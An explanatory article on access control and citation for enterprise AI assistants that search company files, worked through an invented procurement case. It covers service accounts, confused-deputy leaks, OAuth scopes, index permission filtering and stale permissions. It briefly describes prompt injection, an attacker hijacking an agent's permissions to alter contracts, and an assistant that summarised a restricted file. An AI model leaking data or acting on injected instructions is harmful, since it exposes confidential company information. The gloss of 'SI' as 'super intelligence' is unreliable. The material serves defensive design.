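# Least-privilege access and source citation as controls for AI systems that read internal business data

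## How an AI assistant reads a company's files, and what the two controls are for

Many companies now give their staff an AI assistant that answers questions using the company's own files, email and chat. The assistant runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to write by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. That training usually did not include the company's private contracts or emails, so other software has to find the relevant passages and give them to the model with the question.

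Companies commonly put two controls on an AI assistant that reads their files. Least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs, limits what the assistant can read. Source citation links statements in an answer to the documents or passages that supposedly support them, so that a reviewer can check the answer before anyone relies on it. Vendors tend to offer the two together. In *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT*, OpenAI announced a feature that searches a company's Slack messages, SharePoint sites and Google Drive, and promised that it would respect existing permissions and include citations in every response.

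Many people may need these controls. In the second quarter of 2026, the polling firm Gallup found that 52% of US workers used AI in their role, and about half of those users turned to it for search or research (Kemp, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*). These figures cover workplace AI in general, including tools with no access to company files. A narrower measure is the number of paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can draw on a user's emails, files, chats and meetings. Microsoft (2026) reported more than 30 million in July. Paid seats count licences rather than active users, but use is growing too. Microsoft told investors in October that daily Copilot users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*).

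### Priya's question

We use an invented example throughout. Priya works in procurement and wants to know what it would cost to leave a supplier contract early. Four documents in her company's systems are relevant to her question.

| Document | Contents | Who may open it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The signed contract, with an early-exit fee of £200,000 | Procurement and legal |
| B | A later email thread between the finance director and the head of legal, which cuts the fee to £120,000 | Those two people only |
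| C | An old draft of the contract, with a fee of £250,000 | All staff |
| D | A plan to close a warehouse, meant for directors | All staff, by mistake |

The last column gives each document's permission list, which records who may open it (the technical term is access control list, or ACL). The current fee is £120,000, and Priya cannot open the only document that contains it.

### From the question to the answer

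Before Priya types anything, software copies the company's documents into an index, a searchable copy cut into passages. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence, called retrieval-augmented generation after a method that researchers at Facebook introduced in 2020. The size of the passages is a compromise, because a long passage buries its main point and a short one can lose the context that gave it meaning. In Priya's case, the clause with the £250,000 fee might be on page 14 of document C and the word "draft" only on page 1. Once the software has cut the file up, the assistant can retrieve the clause without the page that marks it as a draft.

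A second model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that places the passage in a space where texts of similar meaning lie close together. When Priya asks her question, the software turns the question into a vector in the same way and looks for the passages nearest to it. This step is retrieval. One common measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

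cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Here q is the vector for the question and p is the vector for a passage. The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Another model then compares the question more closely with the highest-scoring passages, reorders them and keeps the best few.

That arithmetic does not measure whether a passage is still in force. The exit clauses in A and C probably share most of their wording, so they will score almost alike, though only one is binding. The emails in B may score lower than either if the two executives wrote in shorthand. Document D could also turn up, since a plan to close a warehouse is likely to mention its suppliers.

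Software has to compare the permission lists with the identity of the person asking before the model receives any passages, because anything the model receives can end up in the answer. If the check works correctly for Priya, it removes the passages from B and keeps those from A, C and D.

The software then combines the question and the remaining passages into one prompt, the text that the model works from. Microsoft's *Semantic index for Copilot* describes this step in Copilot, where the system appends information from the index to the user's prompt. Because the question and passages reach the model as the same kind of text, the model can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction, a problem called prompt injection.

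The model then writes the answer. As Mu and colleagues point out, it draws on what it learned in training as well as on the passages, so a fluent paragraph about exit fees can mix a figure from document A with a generalisation from its training about how such contracts work. The reader cannot tell the two apart. In principle, citations show which statements come from the documents. Either the model writes them as it goes or other software attaches them afterwards. Priya sees something like "The early-exit fee is £200,000", followed by a link to document A.

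The process described so far uses one search and one set of passages. A growing number of assistants are agents, which also take steps by themselves, such as running more searches or sending messages. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Microsoft built on top of an existing company search system. The model can try up to five phrasings of a question in one search, with up to ten results for each. It can then look for keywords inside a single document, or open the document and read up to 1,800 lines at a time. It continues until it has an answer or has used 15 rounds. Every search result gets a reference number, which the agent uses to open the file and keep track of its sources. When the conversation grows too long, the model summarises its findings and chooses which references to keep, and the software deletes the text behind the others.

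The gain in accuracy can be large. One of the researchers' tests used 150 questions about company financial filings of roughly 140 pages each. The agent, running on the model GPT-5-mini, answered 92% correctly, against 24% for a traditional system that retrieves once and then answers. The same model scored 94% when the researchers gave it the right page, so having to search lowered its accuracy by only two percentage points. The agent used about 115,000 tokens (word fragments) per question, nearly eight times as many as a single search.

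If an agent working for Priya found the £250,000 clause, it could open the file, notice that it was a draft and look for the signed version. It would also read far more of the files it could access. Suresh and colleagues say their system preserves document access controls, but their experiments scored retrieval and answers and did not test for leaks.

### What least privilege is for

The rule of least privilege dates from the era of shared mainframes. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed it among eight design principles for protecting stored data. They wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors. The rule also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects that a privilege has been misused. They gave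 the military's "need-to-know" rule as an example. They did not consider any of the eight principles absolute, but they treated a violation as a warning sign that called for a careful review of the design.

In their terms, a permission list names the "principals" that may access an object, and a principal is whatever the system grants access to and holds accountable. With an assistant, the principal is not obvious. The assistant may act for Priya within her permissions (delegated access), or it may have a service account, an identity of its own whose permissions do not depend on who is asking.

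American security staff are most likely to cite the definition of least privilege from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under NIST's glossary entry *least privilege*, a system should restrict the access of "users (or processes acting on behalf of users)" to the minimum necessary for their assigned tasks. An assistant that searches files for Priya is such a process, so the definition covers it. A second definition in the glossary, from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of security measures, extends the rule to every "entity" in a system. NIST amended the catalogue in August 2025 but did not change the least-privilege control.

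Both the 1975 principle and NIST's wording tie access to a task. A permission list is cruder because it records who may open a document regardless of what they are working on, and whoever set it up may have been careless. Vendors' assurances concern these lists. OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT*, for example, states that ChatGPT "can only access what each user is already allowed to view". An assistant that enforces these permissions can still show Priya the warehouse plan, because the permission list on D lets her in. No part of her job requires the plan, so the company has still failed to apply least privilege.

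Security staff call this state oversharing, and it was common long before assistants arrived. A file like D used to be safe mostly because it was tedious to find. According to *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), Microsoft counts oversharing among the most common risks companies face when they introduce Copilot. Michael Bargury, an executive at the security company Zenity, told John of "many cases" in which agents had revealed material information to employees who should not have had it. Bargury's company sells monitoring for agents and he gave no count, so his remark is evidence that such leaks happen, but it doesn't show how often.

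The words "necessary to complete the job" in the definition set a minimum level of access as well as a maximum. If Priya's job is to establish what leaving the contract would cost, she arguably needs the revised fee in B, and a permission list with two names on it is too restrictive for the task. The finance director may have excellent reasons to keep the thread private, and could give her the fee without sharing the rest. Software can't determine from the permission list alone whether Priya should have access to the thread.

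### What citation is for

Citation helps users catch errors. Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Retrieval reduces this problem by giving the model real text to work from, but the model can then accurately report what the wrong document says. Suppose Priya's assistant tells her that the fee is £250,000. The retrieved passage contains that figure, but the answer is wrong because the passage comes from a draft. The wording of the answer wouldn't warn her, but if it cites document C, she can open the file and see what kind of document it is.

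Vendors are somewhat inconsistent about what citations offer. When OpenAI announced company knowledge, it promised citations in every response and said they would let users see where information came from and "trust the results". OpenAI is more cautious on its help page, where it asks users to verify the information with the citations and refers only to times "when an answer includes citations". Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* tells users that they should still review the sources and confirm critical details before they share or act on an answer. It also warns that Copilot can give outdated answers when a user points it at an earlier version of a file, which is similar to Priya's trouble with the draft.

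A citation points to the source of an answer, but it catches errors only if someone checks that source. Least privilege works even when the user isn't paying attention, because the software can refuse to fetch a document.

Neither control can replace the other. Suppose the assistant tells Priya about the planned warehouse closure and cites document D. The citation may fully support the answer, but it does not stop Priya from learning something the directors meant to keep to themselves. It may even make the disclosure worse, because the link takes her to the rest of the plan.

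Similarly, least privilege does not ensure that an answer is true. Everyone in the company, including Priya, is allowed to read the old draft, so no access rule will keep its £250,000 figure out of her answer. Tidying the permission lists would close off D but would not prevent that mistake. Even if the assistant ignores the draft, keeps her out of the private emails and cites the signed contract accurately, its answer will be £200,000, which is £80,000 too high.

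## Whose permissions the assistant uses

When an assistant fetches a document for Priya, the system that stores the document checks either the permissions of the assistant's own service account or Priya's. A stricter company can also limit the assistant to the documents each task requires. These choices determine which of documents A to D reach the model, and therefore which exit fee Priya sees.

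### A service account with broad access

An administrator sets up a service account by creating an identity for the assistant, much as they would for a new employee, and giving it permission to read the company's files. The assistant's software holds a credential for that identity, such as a secret key. When Priya asks about the exit fee, the software presents the credential to the file store, which checks the service account's permissions and returns all four documents. The file store's log shows a request from the assistant and may contain no mention of Priya.

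Companies have practical reasons to use a service account. To build an index, software has to read every document before anyone asks a question, often at night when no user is signed in. Other jobs, such as producing a weekly list of contracts about to expire, aren't run for a particular user. A service account can also have narrow permissions, and one that could open only the folder of signed contracts would fit least privilege quite well.

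If the assistant uses a broad account, the file store gives it document B whether or not Priya is allowed to read it. Only the assistant's own software can then keep B from her, by filtering the results against her permissions. Suppose an engineer forgot to build that filter. Priya asks whether the fee has changed since the company signed the contract, and the assistant correctly tells her that it is now £120,000. She has learned the outcome of a private conversation between two executives without breaking any rule or knowing that the conversation took place.

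### The confused deputy

Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with more authority than its user ends up using that authority for the user's purposes. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), explained it with a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write files in the compiler's own directory, so that it could save statistics on how people used the programming language. That directory also held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

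Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The part that wrote the debugging output had been correct until someone gave the compiler its extra permission. In his diagnosis, the compiler drew authority from both the user and Tymshare but could not specify to the operating system which authority to use for a given file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy's preferred solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises whoever holds it to use that file. A user who wants output in a particular file must then give the compiler a capability for it, so a user without a capability for the billing file cannot direct output there.

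An assistant that runs under a broad service account has the same problem as the compiler. Priya asks the question, but the file store checks only the permission the company gave the assistant, which lets it read everything. Unlike the compiler, the assistant only reads, so it can disclose document B but can't overwrite it. The mistake is also easier to trigger, because Priya doesn't need to know a file's name, as Tymshare's user did. She only has to ask about the fee, and retrieval will find the emails.

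Attackers can also exploit the same weakness. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies, gives an invented example close to Priya's work. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's permissions, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they show a trusted agent at work.

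### Delegated access and the consent screen

With delegated access, the assistant has no separate authority over the files. Microsoft's white paper *Security risks for customers using other AI tools to egress Microsoft 365 data* describes how this works for a connector, software that links an outside AI product to a company's Microsoft files. The user signs in with a work account and consents to the application. The AI product then receives an access token, data that represents both the user and the application, and sends it with each file request. Microsoft's servers check the user's permissions and return only what that user may open. For Priya, they would return A, C and D. Because the file store does not release B, keeping Priya and the executives' thread separate no longer depends on a filter in the assistant.

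Many connectors get their tokens through OAuth, a standard for giving one program limited access to data that another program holds. The alternative is for Priya to give the assistant her password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that sharing passwords with agents has quickly become common and leaves an organisation unable to tell who did what.

An OAuth consent screen names the application and lists the scopes it requests. A scope is a category of access, such as "read all mail" or "read files". When Priya clicks "accept", the service that holds her data issues a token that carries those scopes. A scope for reading files does not add to her permissions, so the assistant still can't open B. Both Priya's permissions and the scopes therefore limit what the assistant can read with the token.

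Scopes are usually defined by kind of data, which rarely matches what a task needs. Priya's question might require one contract and a few messages about it, but "Read all mail" also covers her exchange with her manager about sick leave and every bid a supplier has ever emailed her. According to NIST, concern about such coarse scopes led to an extension of OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets an application ask for more specific access. An assistant could, for example, request access to one supplier's folder. This works only if the service that stores the files can interpret and enforce the request.

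Companies can also narrow a grant by making it read-only, which stops the assistant from sending or deleting Priya's mail. An assistant that only answers questions has little need for more access. But it can still read the entire mailbox, so a read-only grant does not prevent it from disclosing her mail in an answer.

Short-lived tokens mainly limit the damage from theft, because anyone who obtains an ordinary token can use it until it expires. NIST notes that people often leave tokens and keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Some systems also tie each token to a secret key, so that a stolen token is useless on its own. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. Even with a short expiry, many applications can renew a token without asking the user again, and an hour is enough time for software to copy a mailbox.

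If the assistant asks Priya for consent each time it needs something new, she will probably start clicking "allow" without reading, and the record will show her consent even though she made no real decision. The NIST post compares this to a known attack in which criminals send someone login prompts until the person gets tired and approves one.

### Microsoft's tests of outside connectors

In its white paper, Microsoft compared Copilot with the business versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Microsoft sells Copilot and recommends it over the other three, so the comparison is partly a sales document. For the tests, Microsoft asked each product to summarise a named SharePoint file, changed the restrictions on the file, and recorded what happened. The results date from 18 May 2026, and the paper does not state how many attempts each result is based on.

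Under ordinary permissions, none of the four assistants could read a file that the user had no access to. OpenAI gives the same assurance about ChatGPT. Microsoft adds that some ChatGPT and Gemini connectors copy files in advance and apply the permissions in force when they last synchronised. If the legal department removed Priya from the access list for document A this morning, such a connector might still use A to answer her questions this afternoon.

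The products differed in how they handled rules that companies add on top of permissions. In one test, Microsoft used a data loss prevention policy, a rule that stops software from handling certain sensitive material. Copilot did not process the file, but the other three products did. Microsoft counts this against its competitors, but it describes the policy as "configured to block Copilot processing", so the result was to be expected. The finding is still useful to companies that assume such a policy covers every assistant they use.

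Microsoft also restricted a site to certain groups and tested the assistants as a user outside those groups. Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini did not provide the file. Claude reported that it had found the file and gave a high-level summary based on search metadata, the descriptive information that a search system stores about a document. If Claude's connector fetches data in real time, as Microsoft's notes imply, that metadata presumably came from Microsoft's own servers, and the fault might lie at least partly with the file store.

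Microsoft's more general warning applies to delegated access with any outside vendor. Even if the file store checks Priya's permissions correctly, it can still send the contents of document A to another company, which may store or reuse them under its own rules. The permission list on A records which employees may read it, but not which software vendors may process it.

### Access limited to the overlap

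A company can go beyond delegated access and require every document to pass three tests:

allowed = user ∩ assistant ∩ task

The assistant can read only documents in user ∩ assistant ∩ task, the overlap of three sets. "User" is the set of documents the person may open, "assistant" is the set the company has approved this assistant to read for anyone, and "task" is the set relevant to the job at hand.

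Suppose Priya's company has connected the assistant to its shared drives but not to anyone's mailbox, so the assistant's set is {A, C, D}. Priya's own set is also {A, C, D}. The task covers files and emails about this supplier's contract, which gives {A, B, C}. For Priya, the calculation is:

{A, C, D} ∩ {A, C, D} ∩ {A, B, C} = {A, C}

The warehouse plan drops out because it has nothing to do with the contract, even though someone opened it to all staff by mistake. The assistant's own limit makes no difference here, since Priya can't open the emails anyway. It does matter when the head of legal, who may open all four documents, asks the same question:

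{A, B, C, D} ∩ {A, C, D} ∩ {A, B, C} = {A, C}

The head of legal took part in the conversation that lowered the fee, but the assistant still can't find that conversation. The company has protected its mailboxes, but as a result the assistant gives an out-of-date answer.

| Arrangement | What the assistant can read for Priya | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Broad service account with no filter | A, B, C, D | It gives the current fee of £120,000 and discloses the private emails |
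| Delegated access | A, C, D | It gives £200,000 or £250,000 and may mention the warehouse plan |
| Overlap of user, assistant and task | A, C | It gives £200,000 or £250,000 and cannot mention the plan |

The old draft is still included because it is about the contract. A narrower description of the task, such as "signed contracts and later amendments", would exclude it, but software could apply that description only if someone had marked C as a draft. An overlap can only remove documents, so no version of it would give Priya the current fee.

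### The dispute over "same access as the user"

There is a good case for giving an assistant exactly the user's existing permissions. The company already maintains its permission lists, so it doesn't have to write a second set of rules for the assistant. Priya can easily predict what the assistant will be able to open. An answer drawn from A, C and D also contains nothing she could not have found by reading the files herself.

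The first argument against giving the assistant Priya's permissions is that least privilege ties access to a task, while her permissions cover her whole job. She may be able to open the contracts of 200 suppliers when her question concerns only one of them. An employee's extra access does limited harm because no person has time to read everything, but an agent does. NIST warns that agents work at a speed and scale far beyond people's, and that with broad access they may use data or tools that nobody expected them to use.

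An agent that runs under Priya's account also makes the logs harder to interpret, because everything it does appears under her name. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions asked NIST for a clear distinction between what a person intended and what an agent carried out. Unlike a shared password, a token that identifies both the user and the application makes that distinction possible.

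The disagreement comes partly from different worries. If the worry is that Priya will learn something she shouldn't, her own permissions are the natural limit, and a task limit mostly helps with mistakes such as the one on document D. If the worry is that the assistant will malfunction, or that a stranger's email will misdirect it through prompt injection, her permissions determine how much the company could lose. The fact that Priya could already read the data then offers little protection, because someone else may receive it. Hardy also noticed this risk, and called the Trojan horse, a harmful program that misuses the authority of whoever runs it, the "companion problem" to the confused deputy.

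Supporters of the simpler rule reasonably reply that people often don't know what a task needs until they have done it. Nobody who set up Priya's search would have known that two executives had changed the fee by email. In the AgenticRAG tests described earlier, an agent that could keep searching was far more accurate than a system that searched once. Those tests did not vary the agent's permissions, but a tight task limit could plausibly reduce that gain.

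An agent could instead start with narrow access and ask for more. In comments on agent security, SpruceID, an identity software company, proposed that the agent should send these requests to a human approver or another authorised agent, and write them so that someone who has not followed the work can understand them. This would suit Priya's case if the request went to the finance director. If the assistant first asked Priya for permission to open "Re: reduced exit fee", the request itself would reveal the email's subject to her. Frequent requests would also bring back the problem of people approving without reading.

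The more independently an agent works, the stronger the case for limiting its access to what the task requires. When an employee asks one question and reads the answer herself, her permissions are a defensible limit. An agent that works unattended for hours, or that reads email from outside the company, could do much more damage with the same access.

### What the official texts recommend

On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced the guidance that contains the procurement example. Six agencies from the countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) wrote it, and they take the stricter side of the dispute. They say organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally,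 this advice would rule out an agent for Priya's question, because contract terms are commercially sensitive. But an assistant that searches once and writes an answer is closer to what the agencies call generative AI, which they treat separately.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise companies to limit an agent's rights to the exact resources, operations and periods it needs, and to use credentials that expire when the job ends. They recommend that software check authorisation at every request, because an agent that checks only at start-up may keep relying on a permission that someone has since withdrawn. One of their examples of excessive access is a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

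The agencies also recommend that every agent have its own identity and cryptographic keys. An agent can have its own identity without the broad permissions of a service account. The identity lets the company log which agent acted, while the agent's access can still depend on Priya's. The agencies support their advice with invented scenarios and do not estimate how often excessive access causes harm, so the guidance is better evidence of expert opinion than of the size of the problem.

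NIST has so far asked more questions about agent authorization than it has answered. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) proposed a project on how existing identity standards could apply to agents. They asked how to establish least privilege for an agent when its required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", which is the central difficulty in the dispute. They also asked how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to handle delegation when it acts on someone's behalf.

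They also ask how a company should judge the sensitivity of information that an agent has combined from several sources, and how it should decide whether the user may see it. None of the arrangements for Priya deals with this, because each one checks documents separately. She might be entitled to read each of ten files and, with an agent's help, work out from them something the directors have not announced.

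Booth and colleagues put retrieval-augmented generation outside the project's scope. A simple assistant that searches once on Priya's behalf would probably fall outside it, while an agent that decides what to look for next would probably fall within it. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's August post drew on those comments, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October. The project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments, and NCCoE was still soliciting more there in November. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.) The project's planned practice guide has not yet appeared.

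### Chains of agents

Delegation becomes harder to follow when one agent passes work to another. Priya's agent might ask one subagent to read the contract and another to search for later changes. The February paper includes questions about agents that act on behalf of people, but none specifically about such chains. In the August post, NIST mentions a specification called Transaction Tokens, which would carry authorisation information along the chain and help ensure that rights shrink as agents pass them on.

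Each subagent should be able to read only what its parent may read and its own part of the work requires. If Priya's agent may read A and C, a subagent that only has to summarise the signed contract should receive A. If that subagent instead had a broad service account of its own, Priya's agent could ask it about the fee, and the subagent could read B with its own permissions and pass the private emails back to Priya. This would be the confused deputy problem again, one step further from anyone who might notice it. To make such chains easier to trace, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that companies stop agents from delegating without approval unless each grant has an expiry time and a record of who gave it to whom.

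Standards bodies are still debating what that record should contain. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) lists delegated authority among the field's complex long-term questions. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) describes discussions at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, about what a service needs to know when a subagent contacts it. She points out that a service can establish that an agent has authority for an action without learning who granted it. For instance, a subagent might prove that it may read document A without revealing that Priya is asking about leaving the contract. Flanagan is concerned about privacy, because a detailed record of delegation can also reveal what a person was trying to do.

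## How permissions are enforced when the assistant searches

The file store can check Priya's permissions when the assistant requests a file, but a shared index already holds passages from all four documents, including the executives' emails and the contract. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same problem for program code. An index of many repositories combines material that a company had kept separate, and an agent that searches it without a permission check can read code its operator cannot open.

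The search itself will not exclude the emails about the exit fee, because they closely match Priya's question. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues that software must therefore apply permissions when it chooses what the model will read.

### Permission lists in the index

The usual method is to copy each document's permission list into the index along with its text. An entry for document B would contain one passage, its vector, a link to the email thread and the names of the two people who may open it. Every passage needs its own copy of the list because retrieval fetches passages rather than whole documents. If a contract is split into 120 passages and the legal department changes who may open it, the software must update 120 entries. For this reason, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the method brittle where policies are complex or change.

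Whether the index stores groups or individuals affects how much of it must change when an employee moves to another department. If the access list on document A contains the group "Procurement", the software can look up Priya's groups when she asks a question, so her transfer requires no change to the index. If the indexing software has replaced the group with its members' names, it must find and correct every entry that includes her.

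### Filtering after the search

The software can search the whole index first and remove forbidden passages afterwards. In OpenFGA's *rag authorization*, part of the documentation for an open-source permission service, the software fetches the candidate documents, checks whether the user may view each one, and passes only the permitted ones to the model. It can send all the checks in a single request. OpenFGA describes filtering after the search as the most common approach, and it works without any permission data in the index.

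The trouble is that forbidden passages take up places in the results. Suppose Priya may read 20% of the top results for a typical question. If the software fetches ten passages and then filters them, it keeps two on average:

10 × 0.20 = 2

To keep ten on average, it has to fetch 50:

10 ÷ 0.20 = 50

*Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) calls this multiplier the inflation factor and defines it as the number of entries in the index divided by the number the user may read, rounded up. Priya's inflation factor is five.

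Even 50 is often too few. If each result independently had a 20% chance of being readable, a search that fetched 50 would keep fewer than ten about 44% of the time, and one that fetched only ten would keep none about 11% of the time. Real searches probably run short more often, because restricted documents cluster by subject, and a question about redundancies will match personnel files that are nearly all closed. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), which studies how to hide suspect documents from search, shows that software fetching α times as many results as it needs runs short exactly when the hidden share exceeds 1 − 1/α. With α = 5 that limit is 80%, which is the average share hidden from Priya.

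Late filtering also leaves less room for error, because a filter that fails lets forbidden passages through to the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates late filtering as insufficient on its own. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 studies of protections for retrieval systems and concluded that late checks are far riskier than early ones. It cites an experiment by Namboothiri in which late checks exposed unauthorised material in 86.1% of ordinary queries. "Exposed" may mean only that the search fetched the material, so the figure is not necessarily the share of answers that leaked it.

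### Filtering before the search

If the software restricts the search to passages Priya may read, it can use all ten of the nearest results and doesn't need to fetch 50. It can get a list of her permitted documents and search only those, or compare her groups with the permission list in each entry as it searches.

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) tested permission checks in assistants that store notes about earlier work. Searching without these checks put forbidden items into 82% of 100,000 prompts, while checking permissions before ranking put none into 200,000. Checking before ranking also raised recall, the share of relevant and permitted items that the search found, by about 30 percentage points over the unrestricted search, presumably because forbidden items no longer crowded out useful ones. Filtering after ranking matched that recall, but the test had only eight distracting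 items, too few to fill the 20 results that the filter examined.

Filtering first can slow searches of a large index or make them miss results. Many indexes link each entry to its near neighbours, so a search can follow links towards the question instead of comparing it with every vector. If most entries are off limits, the search may run out of permitted links before it reaches the right passage. In one of Han and colleagues' tests, a method that follows only permitted entries through a shared index found fewer than 40% of the results it should have. A version with more links per entry found 94% to 97%.

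A company could instead build a separate index for each role, so that procurement staff search only what procurement may read. Documents that several roles share then need several copies. On three test collections with 64 to 87 roles each, Han and colleagues calculated that this would take 5 to 15 times the storage. *HONEYBEE* (2025) had earlier treated the choice as a problem of finding the fastest way to divide the index within a fixed storage limit. Han and colleagues divide the passages more finely, by the exact combination of roles that may read them, and duplicate only the groups where a copy saves the most searching. With about 10% extra storage, their method found at least 99% of the correct results in the test where the shared index did badly. It was also two to six times as fast, on average, as the better of two earlier ways of splitting an index.

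The advantage depends on how much of the collection the user is allowed to read. Han and colleagues found that for users allowed to read more than about 80% of it, searching one shared index and filtering the results works better, since there is little to remove. A director might therefore need a different search path from Priya's. The study used synthetic permission policies and measured search results rather than finished answers.

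Smaller companies may not face much of a trade-off between search speed and preventing leaks. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) put vectors and permissions in one ordinary database instead of the usual separate systems. On 50,000 documents, searches limited to a single tenant (one of several customers sharing the system) took 74% less time. Liu and colleagues report that leaks between tenants fell from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. Some of the speed gain may have come from using fewer systems.

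A system can combine these methods. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a worked example that filters on stored permissions first, checks the results again before they reach the model, and keeps the most restricted class of documents in a separate index. Priya's company might put board papers and personnel files in that index.

### Asking the source system live

With delegated access, an assistant can send Priya's search to each source system instead of using a central index. The file store applies its current permissions, so there is no second copy of the permission list to go out of date. The answer has to wait for the slowest system, and an agent that searches many times for one question multiplies the delay. The quality of the answer also depends on how well each system searches. An old file store that matches only exact words might miss a clause headed "termination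 charge" when Priya asks about an exit fee.

The software could also search the index first, then check permissions in the source system only for the passages it found. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* describes the tradeoff between this check and a filter inside the index. The check uses current permissions but can leave too few results because it comes after the search. The filter avoids that shortage but may use outdated permissions. Using both would make sense for sensitive collections. The filter would remove most forbidden passages, and the live check would only have to catch those whose permissions had changed since the last index update.

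### Stale permissions

Suppose an employee leaves a project at 9:00 a.m. and the owner immediately removes him from its documents. He can no longer open them in the file store. But if the search index updates only at midnight, its copy of the permission list still includes him until then, and the assistant can quote the documents to him for another 15 hours. Hourly updates would cut the longest delay to an hour.

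The lag also affects people who gain access. If the finance director shared the email thread with Priya at 9:00, she could open it herself straight away, but until midnight the assistant might still tell her that the fee was £200,000.

An agent can do more with those 15 hours than a person can. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026), which studies how to withdraw an agent's authority, models the exposure as growing with the agent's speed multiplied by the length of the window:

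exposure ∝ speed × time

In the 15 hours before midnight, someone who runs four searches an hour could make 60, and an agent that runs 200 an hour could make 3,000. The paper proposes limiting the use of outdated permissions by the number of operations instead of by time. If the software had to confirm an agent's permissions after every 50 searches, a faster agent would reach the next check sooner.

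Deleted documents can also remain partly recoverable. Liu and colleagues describe research by Chakraborttii and others showing that some indexes mark a deleted entry as removed but keep its vector until someone rebuilds the index, and that an attacker can partly reconstruct the text from that vector. The attacker needs access to the index itself, so the risk comes more from administrators and intruders than from Priya.

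Rebuilding the index can cause problems if people search it before the rebuild finishes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends building the new index privately from a fixed snapshot, then switching to it in one step. It also recommends comparing the index with its sources at regular intervals, which would catch a permission change that the normal update missed.

### Copies that lose their permission list

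The text an assistant produces from documents doesn't automatically inherit their permissions. One example is text in a cache, which stores recent answers so the assistant doesn't have to write them again. Suppose the head of legal asks about the exit fee in the morning and the assistant correctly answers £120,000. Priya asks the same question in the afternoon. If the cache matches questions by their wording alone, she receives the morning's answer, and the filter on document B never runs because the software never searches.

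Saved chats can also reveal a document's contents after a user loses access to it. If Priya moves to marketing, the file store will stop her from opening document A, but her old conversations may still quote it.

Summaries raise a harder question about who should be able to read them. A cautious rule admits only the people who may open every source:

readers(summary) = readers(A) ∩ readers(B)

Under this rule, only the head of legal can read a summary of the contract and the emails. The finance director wrote half the email thread, but he can't read the summary because he is in neither procurement nor legal. A company might reasonably let someone approve exceptions. The software can apply the rule only if it has recorded which documents went into the summary.

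Assistant memory, the notes that an assistant keeps for later conversations, also needs a record of where each note came from. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) describes a guard that removes memories already marked as revoked before the model reads them. Where two memories contradict each other, it generally withholds the older one, up to a set limit. The guard relies on other software to mark revocations. If the finance director restricts access to the thread behind a note that reads "exit fee now £120,000", the note will not be marked as revoked unless the memory system stored a link to that thread.

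### Links between records

Some assistants' indexes also include a knowledge graph, a map of the people, companies and projects that documents mention. This helps the assistant answer questions that draw on several sources. After finding the contract, it can use the supplier's name to find other documents about that supplier. In Priya's case, it can go from document A, which she is allowed to read, to the supplier and then to document B.

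The supplier's entry in the graph usually has no permission list, because many documents with different readers mention it. If the software checks permissions only during the initial search, it can still follow the link to the emails. *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) compares this to the confused deputy problem, because the software that follows the links can read the entire graph.

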